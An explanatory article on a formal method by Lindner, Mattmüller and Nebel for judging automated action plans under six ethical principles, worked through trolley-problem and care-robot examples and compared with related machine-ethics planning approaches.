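# Checking Action Plans for Moral Permissibility Under Several Ethical Theories

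## What the method needs to know about a plan

Checking an action plan for moral permissibility means deciding, before a machine acts, whether an ethical principle allows its plan. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel, computer scientists at the University of Freiburg in Germany, published three versions of a formal method for these checks between 2018 and 2020. The method belongs to machine ethics, which studies how to build moral constraints into autonomous machines such as cars and household robots. It takes a finished plan and a description of the situation, and returns a separate verdict under each of six principles. One principle rules out bad acts, one requires the best reachable outcome, three restrict harm in different ways, and the principle of double effect allows some harm as a side effect.

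### Why judge a whole plan

The plans come from an automated planner, a program that takes the current state of the world, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) mention typical jobs such as tidying a children's room with a mobile robot and inspection missions by underwater vehicles. Planning researchers have mostly looked for a plan that works, or the best one by some measure such as cost. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) argued that once planners make decisions that matter to people, the ethical consequences of their plans need attention too.

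Machine ethics had traditionally applied its principles to one action at a time. Planning involves decisions about a huge number of actions, and judging each one separately can lead to mistakes. Suppose a robot in a care home has to give a sleeping patient a dose of medicine. Waking the patient lowers the total value from 0 to −2, and giving the dose then raises it to 8. A utilitarian, who always wants the best available outcome, would forbid waking the patient if that action were judged alone, because −2 is worse than the 0 that comes from leaving the patient asleep. The robot would then never give the dose. Judged as a whole, the plan is better than doing nothing, because it ends at 8. Lindner and colleagues describe this general pattern as an early investment for the sake of a later benefit.

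A defender of step-by-step judgement who credits the waking with the dose it makes possible has to look at the rest of the plan, and so more or less concedes that steps can't be judged in isolation. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, likewise observe that a planner's isolated decisions may make no sense without their context.

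### From HERA to plans

The method grew out of HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots*, describe how it represents a situation as a network of causes and effects in which every option consists of exactly one action. They ran it on a robot named IMMANUEL. The library offered several principles side by side, and its authors gave three reasons for that:

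- If several principles accept a course of action, more people may find it acceptable.
- If the principles disagree, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask a human.
- Developers can give different robots different moral views, and so different personalities.

The first is a guess about people, and the authors presented the need for several theories as a claim they had still to investigate. The second is most clearly relevant to the later work, which also keeps the verdicts separate and has no formula for merging them. The library is still used for teaching. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* slides point students to versions in Python and Prolog, with a tutorial on moral planning domains among the materials.

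Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extended the method to plans in a 2018 paper for a workshop on explainable planning, an earlier version of *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They formalised five principles and hoped that a planner could use them to explain to a user why one plan is morally preferable to another. The 2019 paper, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, kept the title and added a sixth principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. The definitions below come from that paper. A third version by the same researchers, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. Its abstract, reproduced in *Felix Lindner Publications*, gives the same two aims as the conference paper, which are to extend moral judgement from actions to plans and to study how hard such judgements are to compute.

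### The planning task

A planning task has four parts, written Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. V is a finite set of variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A is the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and s⋆ the goal. A fact gives one variable a value, such as "patient = asleep", and a state gives every variable a value. The initial state is therefore a complete description, while the goal lists only the facts that must hold at the end. In the care home example, the variables are *patient* and *dose*, the initial state is "patient = asleep, dose = due" and the goal is "dose = taken".

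Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform the action, and an effect. Giving the dose has the precondition "patient = awake" and the effect "dose := taken". A conditional effect, written φ ▷ v:=d, sets variable v to the value d if φ holds and otherwise does nothing. All conditions refer to the state just before the action, so one effect cannot trigger another effect of the same action. If two effects of an action would give the same variable different values, their conditions must be unable to hold together. Variables that the action does not set keep their values.

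A plan is a sequence π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩ of the agent's actions in which every action is applicable when it is taken and the final state sₙ satisfies the goal. The actions always include the empty action ε, which has no precondition and no effect.

Some things happen by themselves at set times, and the formalism represents them as exogenous events (the papers call them exogenous actions). An exogenous event has a precondition and an effect, like any other action, plus a set of time points. At each of those points, the event takes place if its precondition holds. Each step applies the agent's action first, then every event due at that moment, to produce the next state. Events due together must not interfere with one another. If a plan ends before the last scheduled event, empty actions extend it to that time. Without them, a one-step plan could end before the trolley in the examples below had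 hit anyone.

The method assumes that plans are deterministic. The initial state is known, each action has a definite result, and events occur at fixed times. The method therefore cannot directly represent a medicine that works 70% of the time.

### Moral values

So far the task contains nothing moral. The modeller adds that with a function u, which assigns a real number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact:

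u : A_endo ∪ F → ℝ

Here A_endo is the set of the agent's own actions and F is the set of facts. A negative number marks something morally bad, zero something neutral, and a positive number something good. The numbers can be any real numbers, not just −1, 0 and 1, because utilitarian comparisons require degrees of good and bad. Exogenous events are not assigned numbers, but the facts they bring about are.

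The value of a state is the sum of the values of all facts that hold in it:

u(s) = Σ u(v=d), over every fact v=d true in s

When a principle depends on consequences, the relevant sum is the total value of the facts in the plan's final state, excluding the values of the actions. In the care home, with −2 for "patient = awake", 10 for "dose = taken" and 0 for the other facts, the final state is worth −2 + 10 = 8.

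An action's value also need not match the values of its effects. An action can have the value 0 although all its effects are bad, or a negative value although its effects are good. Lindner and colleagues allow this deliberately, since under deontological theories acts are good or bad in themselves, whatever follows from them. In an example from the HERA paper, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he does. A modeller who thinks lying is wrong because of what it does to people can give −1 to the resulting false belief, while one who thinks lying is wrong in itself can give −1 to the act. Lindner and colleagues treat both choices as legitimate. A principle that depends only on the values of acts will be affected by the −1 in the second model but not in the first.

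The modeller supplies every number, including how bad a death or a lie is, and is responsible for any consistency between them. The method also leaves out harm along the way unless the modeller arranges for it to be counted. If the patient falls asleep again after taking the dose, "patient = awake" no longer holds at the end, so the total rises to 10 and the lost sleep is not counted. To count it, the modeller has to add a fact such as "woken = yes", which stays true until the end, and move the −2 to that fact.

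### What happens when a step is missing

Several of the principles depend on what the parts of a plan contribute. Applying them requires asking what would have happened without a certain action, or if that action had lacked one of its effects. Under the ordinary rules, these questions often have no answer, because one inapplicable action makes the whole sequence inapplicable. For example, if the robot does not wake the patient, it cannot give the dose, and there is no final state to inspect.

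Lindner and colleagues therefore run altered plans under a more lenient rule. They replace the missing step with the empty action, or delete the effect in question, and rerun the plan from the start. They carry out each later action if its precondition holds and skip it otherwise. Without the waking step, the robot skips the dose, the patient stays asleep, and the final state is worth 0. An action that still applies may have different effects than in the original plan, because different conditions may now hold.

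Replacing a step with the empty action, instead of closing the gap, keeps the timing of every later step the same relative to exogenous events. The workshop version also allowed dropping steps outright, which could move a later action from after an event to before it.

When an action is inapplicable, the formula for skipping it sets the next state equal to the current one. Read literally, this also suspends any exogenous event due at that moment, as if the trolley stopped because the robot's next action was impossible. Treating the skipped action as an empty one would let the event go ahead, which is probably the intended meaning. The difference doesn't affect either trolley model below.

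A real robot that found its patient asleep would presumably make a new plan instead of continuing the old one. The rule is therefore a poor prediction of what a robot would do, but it is a reasonable way to isolate what one step contributes to a fixed plan.

### The two trolley models

The definitions are tried out on two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment credited to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the classical version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. In the two models below, *man* stands for the one person and *men* for the five.

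| | Classical trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | man (alive, dead); men (alive, dead); tram (start, l, r); lever (l, r) | man (onBridge, deadOnTrack); men (alive, dead) |
| Initial state | man=alive, men=alive, tram=start, lever=r | man=onBridge, men=alive |
| Goal | men=alive | men=alive |
| Agent's action | *pull*, no precondition: lever=l ▷ lever:=r; lever=r ▷ lever:=l | *push*, precondition man=onBridge: man:=deadOnTrack |
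| Exogenous event *advance* | at times 1 and 2: a tram still at the start moves to the side the lever is set to (l or r); a tram already on r kills the five (men:=dead), and one already on l kills the one (man:=dead) | at time 1: man=onBridge ▷ men:=dead |
| Value of the action | u(pull) = 0 | u(push) = −1 |
| Values of the facts | man: alive 1, dead −1; men: alive 5, dead −5; all tram and lever facts 0 | man: onBridge 1, deadOnTrack −1; men: alive 5, dead −5 |
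| Final value after acting | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Final value after doing nothing | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

In the classical model, the lever is initially set to the right-hand track, where the five are. If the bystander pulls it at time 0, the tram rolls onto the left-hand track at time 1 and kills the one man at time 2. If the bystander does nothing, the tram goes right and kills the five. Pulling the lever later has no effect, because the tram is already on the right-hand track. The footbridge model has no lever and does not represent the tram's position. At time 1 the five die if the man is still on the bridge, and otherwise they live.

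Both models produce the same two totals, because the −1 for pushing is assigned to the act and not included in the sum. A principle based only on the value of final states therefore cannot distinguish pulling from pushing. The models differ in the −1 and in how the five survive. In the footbridge model, the man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas in the classical model, the trolley has already been diverted away from them when it hits him.

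The totals depend on scoring survival as well as death. If only deaths were scored, acting would total −1 and doing nothing −5. Acting would still rank higher, but neither total would be positive, so neither option would satisfy a principle that requires more good than bad overall.

Doing nothing is technically not a plan for either task, because the goal is for the five to live and doing nothing leaves them dead. Lindner and colleagues still assess it as the alternative to acting. Krarup and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by modelling the classical case differently. They make *refrain* an action and set the goal to "done", a fact that both pulling and refraining bring about. Their model has no exogenous events. Instead, the initial state includes the fact that the five will die, which pulling removes and refraining leaves unchanged. The values are again 4 and −4.

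## Bad acts, best outcomes and avoidable harm

Four of the six principles need nothing more than moral values, final states and sub-plans, in which the empty action takes the place of some of a plan's steps. Under the 2019 definitions of Lindner and colleagues, they give these verdicts on the two trolley models:

| | Deontological | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lever | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
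| Pushing the man | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Doing nothing (either model) | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

### The deontological principle

A plan π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩ is permissible under the deontological principle if and only if

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for all i = 0, …, n−1

Pulling the lever has the value 0 and passes, while pushing the man has the value −1 and fails. Any act with a negative value rules out a plan, whether that value is −1 or −1000, and good acts elsewhere in the plan can't make up for it. The values of facts don't matter, so standing by while five people die is permissible.

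If the modeller changes only u(push), from −1 to 0, the principle permits the plan, even though the man still falls, dies and stops the trolley with his body. The verdict depends entirely on the label that the modeller chose. The definition has no place for the reasons that deontological theories usually give for why an act is wrong. A deontologist could defend relying on the label, because the theory holds that some acts are wrong in themselves and the method only has to apply that judgement. The label also stays the same in all circumstances, so if pushing a man off a bridge is wrong and pushing him out of the trolley's path is not, the modeller has to write two separate actions.

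This is a lot of work for a realistic robot. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) note in *Principles2Plan* that specifying ethical rules by hand is labour-intensive and depends heavily on context. In their prototype, an expert supplies the planning problem and broad principles, such as beneficence and privacy. A language model then helps turn these into specific rules, which the expert can review and rank before passing them to a planner. This may save labour, but someone still has to decide whether the rules are right.

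### The utilitarian principle

A plan with final state sₙ is permissible under the utilitarian principle if and only if

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for all reachable states s′

In both trolley models, acting ends at 4 and doing nothing at −4. Pulling and pushing therefore pass, and doing nothing fails.

Read literally, however, the definition would forbid pulling as well. Everyone is alive at the start, so the initial state is worth 1 + 5 = 6, which is more than 4. An agent needs no actions to be in that state, so it seems to count as reachable. The same goes for the moment when the trolley has turned onto a track but hasn't yet hit anyone. On this reading no plan could pass, because the bystander can't stop the trolley from moving. Lindner and colleagues point out that the trolley will advance anyway, which leaves only two states to compare, one after acting at time 0 and one after not acting. "Reachable"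 therefore has to mean reachable once all the timed events have run. The formula doesn't include this condition, so a programmer working from it alone could easily miss it. The trolley model of Krarup and colleagues avoids the problem because it counts the five deaths from the start.

The comparison covers all reachable states, including those that don't satisfy the goal, which makes the principle very demanding. Suppose the care-home robot can also dim the lights after giving the dose, so that the patient falls asleep again. A state worth 10 is then reachable, and the original plan, which ends at 8, becomes impermissible even though it achieves the goal and does some good. If none of the best reachable states satisfies the goal, every plan for that goal is impermissible.

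### Harm that is over before the end

Passing harms, such as the lost sleep in the care home, count only if the modeller records each of them as a lasting fact.

In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker instead express values as statements about the whole course of a plan, using linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time. Gφ means that φ holds now and at every later step, and Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later step. FGφ means that φ holds at the end of a finite plan. The value "G(patient = asleep)" would count against any plan that wakes the patient, even if the plan ends well.

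Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, who has two toys to share between Adam and Beth. Three values apply, in order of importance:

1. Subsistence: each child has at least one toy at the end.
2. Property: at no step does anyone take a toy from someone else.
3. Equality: both children have the same number of toys at the end.

Giving one toy to each child satisfies all three. If Rob took Adam's toy back and later returned it, the final distribution would be the same, but the plan would violate property. With only one toy, no plan satisfies all three. The best plan is to give it to one child, which respects property and provides for that child but violates equality. If equality and subsistence swap places in the ranking, Rob should keep the toy.

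The method compares plans on the most important values first, and moves down the ranking only if the plans tie. Grandi, Lorini and Parker preferred this to numerical weights because they didn't want a large number of minor values, such as politeness, to override safety. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues had already developed the approach for a single agent in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022). They also included the agent's own goals in the ranking, and placed them lower for agents with a higher "degree of morality".

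This deals with passing harms more directly than a lasting fact does. But a formula is either true or false of a plan, so once Rob has taken one toy, taking three more does not violate the property value any further. It also compares plans instead of giving a verdict on each.

### Outcomes that are not certain

Like the method of Lindner and colleagues, the temporal-logic approach assumes that actions have definite results. When they don't, the usual solution is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) object to relying on expected utility alone, partly because it puts all outcomes on a single scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which many people would reject.

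They use a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The idea is to imagine looking back on a decision from each way it could turn out, and to ask whether it was right given what one knew at the time. Their planner compares policies, which choose an action for every state and time step, because the agent can't know in advance which states it will encounter. The comparison works as follows:

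1. For each policy, list every possible course of events and its probability.
2. Treat each course of events as an argument that the policy was right.
3. Let an argument for policy A attack an argument for policy B if the answer to two questions is yes. Did A's course of events turn out better than B's according to some moral theory? And was A already expected to do better at the time of the decision?
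4. Add up the probabilities of the courses of events under attack. The total is the policy's "non-acceptability", and the policy with the lowest total wins.

(In the formal definition, a course of events counts once for every attack on it. The paper's worked example counts it only once.)

For instance, a company can either make a beauty product, which is certain to succeed, or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research would have succeeded, choosing the beauty product looks wrong in retrospect, because the company passed up a foreseeable chance to save lives. If the research fails, the beauty product would have been better, but the company had no reason to expect that when it decided. So the answer to the second question is no, and there is no attack. The research has a non-acceptability of 0 and is the better choice.

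Maximising expected utility would presumably lead to the same choice. The two methods always agree if act-utilitarianism is the only theory in use. No argument can attack a policy with the highest expected utility, because no alternative was expected to do better, and every other policy is open to some attack. The procedure makes a difference when there are several theories, or when a theory doesn't work by adding up values. Users can rank the theories so that a higher-ranked theory can block attacks based on a lower-ranked one.

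Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance.

| Theories in use | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | steal | 0.109 |
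| Carla's welfare ranked first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | steal | 0 |
| Equal welfare, plus an absolute ban on stealing | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ranked above Carla's welfare | steal and leave the larger sum of money | 0.147 |

In the first case, the figure is above zero, probably because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. Kolker and colleagues suggest that compensation explains the drop from 0.237 to 0.147, but the last test also moved Carla's welfare down the ranking, so compensation may not fully explain it. The planner responds sensibly to changes in the theories and their ranking, but one small dilemma, with no survey of human judgements, is weak evidence that people would accept its choices more generally.

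The number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The planner counts gains and losses along the way but evaluates each course of events only from its end, whereas Hansson's procedure also evaluates it from earlier points.

### The do-no-harm principle

The utilitarian principle permits killing one person if that leads to the best total. The do-no-harm principle allows no such trade. A plan π with final state sₙ is permissible under it if and only if, for every fact v=d:

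if v=d holds in sₙ and u(v=d) < 0, then v=d also holds in the final state of every sub-plan of π

In other words, a plan fails if leaving out some of its actions would prevent a harm that is present at the end. Pulling the lever fails this test because the man dies and would have lived if the bystander had not pulled it. The five deaths that would follow from not pulling make no difference, since the test applies to each harm separately, without weighing it against others. Pushing fails for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes, because there are no actions to leave out.

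The test for avoidable harm has to try leaving out every subset of the plan's actions. Suppose a gardening robot sprays two chemicals near a pond, and either is enough to kill the fish. If the robot skips only one spray, the other still kills them. A test that left out one action at a time would therefore classify the deaths as unavoidable, even though skipping both sprays would save the fish.

Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing gives the right answer for the pond but misses other cases. Suppose a robot relieves a patient's pain and later does something that brings it back. The patient ends up in pain whether the robot carries out the full plan or does nothing. But if the robot leaves out only the second action, the patient ends up free of pain, so the plan fails. The subset that matters can be of any size, and a plan with n actions has up to 2ⁿ − 1 sub-plans to check besides the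 plan itself.

The opposite order passes: if the patient is free of pain at first, and the robot causes pain and then relieves it, the final state contains no harm, so there is nothing to check. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, points out that a planner therefore can't discard an unfinished plan just because it has caused avoidable harm so far, since a later action might undo the harm.

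An older proposal treats these cases differently. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, were worried about agents that follow orders too literally, such as a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint:

- dont-disturb(C): if C holds at the start, it must still hold after every action. This takes priority over the goal.
- restore(C): if C holds at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise.

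With "the patient is free of pain" as C, the verdicts are:

| Plan | Do-no-harm | dont-disturb | restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause pain, then relieve it | passes | fails | passes |
| Relieve pain, then bring it back | fails | passes | passes |

Lindner and colleagues note that they can reproduce the stricter verdict on the first plan by recording the harm as a lasting fact. The disagreement over the second plan is deeper, because Weld and Etzioni compare a plan's effects with the initial state, while Lindner and colleagues compare them with what would have happened if the agent had left out some of its actions. Under Weld and Etzioni's approach, an agent has no duty to repair harm that was already there, and does nothing wrong by bringing it back.

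Comparing with the initial state makes sense if the agent is the only cause of change, as Weld and Etzioni assume, but it works badly for a trolley that moves by itself. The five are alive at the start, so a bystander who did nothing would count as having violated a constraint to keep them alive. Sub-plans avoid this mistake, but oddly, a robot that loosens a painful bandage to clean a wound and then tightens it again fails the do-no-harm test, while a robot that never touches the bandage passes. One can argue that hurting someone who is no longer in pain is a harm whatever came before, but this is more convincing if tightening the bandage again was unnecessary than if the relief could only be temporary.

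The check also misses harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the owner is going to drain the pond tomorrow, which would also kill the fish. The fish would then be dead by the end of the plan even if both sprays were left out, so the robot passes although it killed them a day early. Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition, under which the robot would count as causing the deaths. In their definition, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect, so sub-plans don't need checking. However, this definition would miss the man's death in the 2019 model of the classical trolley case, where his death is an effect of the trolley's movement and not of pulling the lever. It works in their own model because pulling the lever there directly produces the fact that the one person will die.

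### The Asimovian principle

Do-no-harm permits an agent to do nothing even if it could easily prevent a disaster. The Asimovian principle doesn't, following Asimov's first law, which forbids robots both to injure humans and to let them come to harm through inaction. A plan π with final state sₙ is permissible under it if and only if, for every fact v=d:

if v=d holds in sₙ and u(v=d) < 0, then there is no alternative plan whose final state lacks v=d

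This definition forbids both acting and doing nothing in both trolley cases. Acting leaves one man dead who would otherwise have lived, and doing nothing leaves five dead whom acting would have saved. The definition applies to each harm separately, so an option can fail because of an alternative that is much worse overall. This may be a reasonable description of a tragic dilemma, but it gives a robot no guidance, since the robot must either act or not. A weaker version could forbid a plan only if some alternative avoided its harm without adding another. That would permit both options in the trolley cases, but it still wouldn't help the robot choose.

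Lindner and colleagues prove that every plan permissible under the Asimovian principle is also permissible under do-no-harm. If the plan's final state contains no harm, do-no-harm permits it. If the final state contains some harm v=d, the Asimovian principle ensures that no alternative plan avoids that harm. The alternatives include the plan's sub-plans, so no sub-plan avoids it either, which is what do-no-harm requires.

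The proof works only if "alternative plan" includes sequences of actions that don't reach the goal. Lindner and colleagues use the term this way, since their procedure for checking the principle drops the original goal and looks for any plan that removes the harm. If alternatives had to reach the goal, the classical trolley case would be a counterexample. The only way to save the five is to pull the lever at time 0, so no alternative would spare the one man, and the Asimovian principle would permit pulling the lever while do-no-harm forbids it. The converse of the theorem is false on either reading of the do-no-harm test, because doing nothing in the trolley cases passes do-no-harm but fails the Asimovian test.

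## Harm as a means, and double effect

Of the four principles above, only the deontological one treats pulling the lever and pushing the man differently, and it does so only because the modeller gave pushing a negative value. A more common explanation is that the man on the bridge dies as a means of saving the five, while the man on the sidetrack dies as a side effect. The last two principles rely on this distinction, so they need a definition of "means" that a program can check.

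### What counts as a means

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) sketches a definition of "means" for planners, in which an effect e₁ is a means to an effect e₂ if some action in the plan has e₁ as a precondition and a later action produces e₂.

In their workshop paper, Lindner and colleagues showed what is wrong with this, using a robot that serves tea. Its goal is for Bob and Alice both to have tea, and its plan has three steps:

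1. *announceTea* makes Bob and Alice want tea.
2. *serveBob* requires that Bob wants tea, and gives him some.
3. *serveAlice* requires that Alice wants tea, and gives her some.

Under the definition, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice's having tea, because the wish is a precondition of step 2 and her having tea is an effect of step 3. But Alice would get her tea whether or not Bob wanted any. The definition requires only that the actions come in a certain order, not that one depends on the other. Taken literally, it also excludes the real connection between Bob's wish and Bob's tea, because the same action requires the wish and produces the tea.

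Lindner and colleagues replaced it with a counterfactual test. A fact vₘ=dₘ is a means to a goal fact vₑ=dₑ if and only if

- vₑ=dₑ holds in the plan's final state, and
- for some set of actions in the plan, deleting the effect vₘ:=dₘ from those actions leads to a final state in which vₑ=dₑ does not hold.

The altered plan runs under the lenient rule that skips inapplicable actions. If announcing tea no longer makes Bob want any, the robot skips serving him and still serves Alice. Bob's wish for tea is therefore a means to serving him but not to serving Alice.

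The test has to try deleting the effect from every set of actions that have it. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Either action illuminates the room, so the object goes dark only if the test deletes "room illuminated" from both. In other cases, the test must delete the effect from only some of the actions. Suppose a robot presses a switch twice, and after each press an exogenous event toggles the light and resets the switch. Deleting one press changes the final state of the light, but deleting both does not, because two toggles cancel out.

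Somewhat oddly, if the light was on at the start and the goal is for it to be on, pressing the switch counts as a means to that goal, even though the light would have stayed on if the robot had never touched the switch.

### The do-no-instrumental-harm principle

A plan π with final state sₙ is permissible under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle if and only if no fact v=d meets all of these conditions:

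- v=d is true in sₙ,
- u(v=d) is negative, and
- v=d is a means to some goal fact.

Pushing the man fails the test because, without the effect "man := deadOnTrack", he stays on the bridge and the five die. Pulling the lever passes because the five are safe whether or not the trolley hits the man on the sidetrack.

However, the test deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, so a harm that only an exogenous event produces can never count as a means, even if the agent relies on it. In the classical model, the trolley kills the man, so pulling the lever would still pass even if his death set off an alarm that saved the five. The preliminary definition in the workshop paper also covered the effects of exogenous events.

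This principle can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, even though it forbids only some harms. Lindner and colleagues give an example with three facts, all false at the start: p, a harm h worth −1, and the goal g. The plan is a single action, a₀, which makes p and h true. An exogenous event then makes g true if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true in any case.

- Under the full plan, p and h are both true when the event occurs, so the goal is reached and the harm is present.
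- Without a₀, p and h are both false when the event occurs. The goal is again reached, and the event causes the harm.
- If a₀ happens but lacks the effect h, then p is true and h is false, so the goal is not reached.

Do-no-harm permits the plan, because leaving out a₀ doesn't prevent the harm. The means test forbids it, because deleting h from the effects of a₀ prevents the goal. (The paper prints the deleted fact as h=⊥, "h is false", which must be a slip for h=⊤.)

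A less contrived plan has the same result. Suppose the gardening robot poisons the fish in the pond to collect dead ones for a laboratory today. If the owner is going to drain the pond tomorrow anyway, do-no-harm permits the plan, as before. But the robot would have nothing to collect if the poison didn't kill the fish, so their deaths are a means, and a principle that forbids harm as a means rules the plan out. This verdict seems better, at least to anyone who thinks a victim's short life expectancy doesn't excuse using them.

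The principle is much too strict about small harms. In the care home, being awake counts as a harm and is also a means to giving the dose, so the principle forbids the plan, just as it forbids pushing a man off a bridge. If the robot dims the lights afterwards and the patient falls asleep, the final state no longer includes the harm, so the principle permits the plan.

Philosophers who object to using harm as a means usually mean graver harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that surgeons amputate limbs to save lives and dentists probe for pain. Warren Quinn, whom it discusses, holds only that harm of the more objectionable kind needs a larger benefit to justify it, while the formal principle has no such threshold.

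### The principle of double effect

The principle of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be permissible if one doesn't intend the killing. Lindner and colleagues turn it into five conditions, all of which a plan must meet:

1. The deontological principle permits the plan. Pulling has the value 0 and passes, while pushing has the value −1 and fails.
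2. At least one goal fact has a positive value. Both plans pass, because their goal is for the five to live, which is worth 5.
3. No goal fact has a negative value. Both pass, since there is no other goal fact.
4. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits the plan. Pulling passes and pushing fails.
5. The final state has a positive total value, u(sₙ) > 0. Both pass with a total of 4.

Pulling is therefore permissible, and pushing is impermissible for two separate reasons, both of which a robot could give to a user.

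Conditions 2 and 3 treat the planner's goal as the agent's intention. Condition 2 awkwardly forbids a robot to fetch a newspaper if having the newspaper is worth 0, even though nobody is harmed. The traditional doctrine avoids this problem because it applies only to actions with a bad effect. Krarup and colleagues did not include double effect among their principles, but the only goal fact in their trolley model is "done", worth 0, so both pulling and refraining would fail condition 2.

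The five conditions also leave out the traditional requirement that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. This requirement appears in the version of double effect that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*. If the bystander could also press a brake that stopped the trolley before it hit anyone, the formal principle would still permit pulling the lever and killing the man.

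The verdicts of all six principles are as follows. An asterisk marks verdicts that follow from the definitions but do not appear in the 2019 paper.

| | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Doing nothing (either model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden | permitted* |
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
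| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted* |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden* |

The deontological verdict on doing nothing assumes that the empty action has value 0. Doing nothing passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test because the five die, and no harm can be a means to a goal the agent doesn't reach. It fails double effect because the final state is worth −4. Double effect therefore forbids both pushing the man and doing nothing in the footbridge case, which is a strange result for a doctrine about when an agent may cause harm.

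### Splitting one fact into two

The verdict on pushing depends on a modelling choice. In the footbridge model, a single variable records both where the man is and whether he is alive, so "deadOnTrack" is one fact. Suppose the modeller uses two variables instead, *place* and *life*:

- *push*, precondition place=onBridge: place:=onTrack and life:=dead
- *advance*, at time 1: place=onBridge ▷ men:=dead

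The man's death is still worth −1 and his survival 1, while both places are worth 0. If we delete "life := dead" from the push, the man still lands on the track, the trolley still stops and the five still live, so his death is no longer a means. His being on the track is a means, but it is morally neutral, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits the plan. Double effect still forbids it because the act of pushing is worth −1. If u(push) is also 0, all five conditions hold and double effect permits pushing a man in front of a trolley, even though only the description of the events has changed.

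Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, quotes an example from Philippa Foot in which explorers trapped in a cave can escape by blowing up a fat man. They might argue that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot found this ridiculous, but conceded that defenders of double effect would have trouble saying where to draw the line. Some of them count even surprisingly close harms as unintended. Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone who can defend himself against a potentially lethal attack only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that this person may intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him.

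*The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) attributes the difficulty to how finely intentions can be divided. An agent hardly ever needs to intend the harm itself, so the doctrine needs a criterion for what is too close to harm to count as incidental, and a good one is very hard to find. The fact "deadOnTrack" amounts to a criterion that the modeller applies by hand, which invites bias. Joshua Knobe's experiments, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks pushing is wrong may find it natural to write the fall and the death as one fact.

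A program could instead merge any effects that an action always produces together. That would make the man's death a means again, but it would also rule out too many actions. In the model of Krarup and colleagues, pulling the lever directly removes the threat to the five and creates the threat to the one. If the goal were to save the five, the merged effect would be a means to it, and pulling the lever would be impermissible too.

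Another repair is to give "on the track" a negative value. But standing on a track is bad only because of what a trolley will do. *Plans and their Accomplishment* (Pruss, 2006) formulates the classic principle in terms of "basic evils", which are bad in themselves and not through their connection with something else.

Quinn replies by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement, and harms them in doing so, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. This is true of the man on the bridge, however one describes his death, but not of the man on the sidetrack. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main definition of "means" has a similar effect. Unlike their sketch for planners, it removes everything known about the people and objects involved in the harm, and then checks whether the good effect still occurs. They tested it on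 trolley cases with two people on the main track. Their model has separate facts for position and death, but pushing still fails the test, because nothing stops the trolley without the person pushed.

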